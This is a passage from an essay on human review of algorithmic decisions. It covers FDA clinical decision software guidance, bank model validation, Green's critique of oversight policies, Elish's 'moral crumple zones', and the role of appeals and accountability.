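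To meet the last condition, FDA recommends telling users which patients the software is for, what inputs it needs, and how its makers developed and validated it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. This is probably the most useful item at the bedside, because a nurse can measure a missing blood pressure in a minute but can't determine from a summary of a validation study whether a particular alarm is false. Some developers may need to test whether users can carry out the review, but the guidance does not require this of all developers.

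Like the AI Act, the guidance mentions automation bias by name. FDA says the bias increases when a decision is urgent, so it considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition and remain a device. The invented hospital's alarm would probably be a device, since it warns of a dangerous illness that needs prompt treatment.

FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. In the 2022 version, urgency counted against software under the third condition, which concerns advice to professionals. The law firm Covington reports in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved urgency to the fourth condition but did not change its overall approach or define what makes a decision time-critical. The guidance's examples help only with clear cases. FDA does not intend to enforce its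 device rules on software that recommends conservative treatment or a surgeon for chronic back pain, but it does intend to enforce them when the software addresses acute back pain after an injury. Software that predicts an illness two days ahead would be harder to classify.

The revision also relaxed FDA's treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. This concession is narrower than the looser reading of the third condition that the consultancy Hardian Health describes.

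This leaves the software's maker to judge when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer may not think of others. But requiring a list would not necessarily be safer. In the experiment with radiologists, they accepted wrong answers more often when shown a list of five diagnoses than when shown a single answer.

### Reviewing the model as well as the case

US bank supervisors have long required model reviews that do not depend on an employee catching each error. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk that covered both flawed models and the misuse of sound ones. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are objective enough to find a model's weaknesses and influential enough to get them fixed.

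The guidance divided validation into three parts: examining whether the model's theory and data were sound, monitoring whether it still worked as intended, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Reviewers were supposed to be independent of the people who built and used the model, and banks were also supposed to validate models they bought from others. A hospital that validated its sepsis alarm this way could have found the faults in Epic's first version, because its reviewers would have asked how Epic had defined sepsis and whether antibiotics were among the inputs.

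A reviewer of this kind can spend weeks on a model and find errors that affect thousands of decisions. But she cannot tell whether one applicant's file contains someone else's debt, so a bank still needs a way to correct individual cases.

### Green and Elish on who gets the blame

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot do the checking these policies assign to them, and that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to adopt and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

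His alternative is to oversee institutions. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then examine the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The first part of Green's argument is too strong if it means that human checks always fail. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and some bail judges improved on an algorithm. Poor checking also doesn't prove that a system does more harm than good, since an accurate enough model can improve decisions even if nobody catches its errors.

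The argument is strongest against systems whose safety depends on the reviewer. If an agency concedes that its software is too unreliable to act on alone, but defends using it because an official examines every case, that defense depends partly on how often the official errs. The agency should have to measure that error rate before launch, for example by testing officials on past cases with known outcomes. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance generally requires this.

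Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the official can later be blamed for the system's failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room indicator suggested it had closed, because the indicator showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts nevertheless blamed the operators.

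A rule that requires human review can give every decision a named person who could in theory have stopped it, even if she had only two minutes to decide, no independent evidence and a manager who questioned every override. Because investigators will find her signature more easily than a badly chosen threshold, they may discipline her and leave the threshold as it is.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

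One reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching the model's errors. Article 22 also gives people a right to state their case and contest the result. Someone who is refused a loan or arrested has an interest in being heard by a person who can change the decision, even if hearings do not raise average accuracy.

Appeals can also find errors that routine checks miss. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 300 of them because of mistakes in their records. An employee who checks every refusal against the same records will miss most of these mistakes. Now suppose 600 applicants appeal, including 150 of the 300. One in four appeals involves a mistake, compared with 3 in 100 of all refusals, and the applicants can bring documents the software never had. Similarly, Alvi Choudhury could tell police where he had been on the day of the burglary.

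The other 150 applicants never appeal, perhaps because they don't know about the mistake or lack the time. Appeals therefore cannot replace validation, and they work only if people know that software was involved. Once Article 26 takes effect, organisations that use many types of high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people, though police will follow separate rules. Appeals must also be heard in time to help, which is possible for a loan applicant who can wait a week for a new decision but not for a patient whose alarm failed to sound.

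Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. Unlike a software model, an official can explain her decision to a tribunal, apologise for it and be penalised for it. But Elish's objection still applies if the official had no real power over the result. Holding her responsible is fair only for what she had the time, information and authority to do. She is at fault if she ignored an alibi that she could have checked with one phone call. But if her employer expected her to approve 300 matches in a shift, the people who set that pace should answer for the errors she had no time to find.
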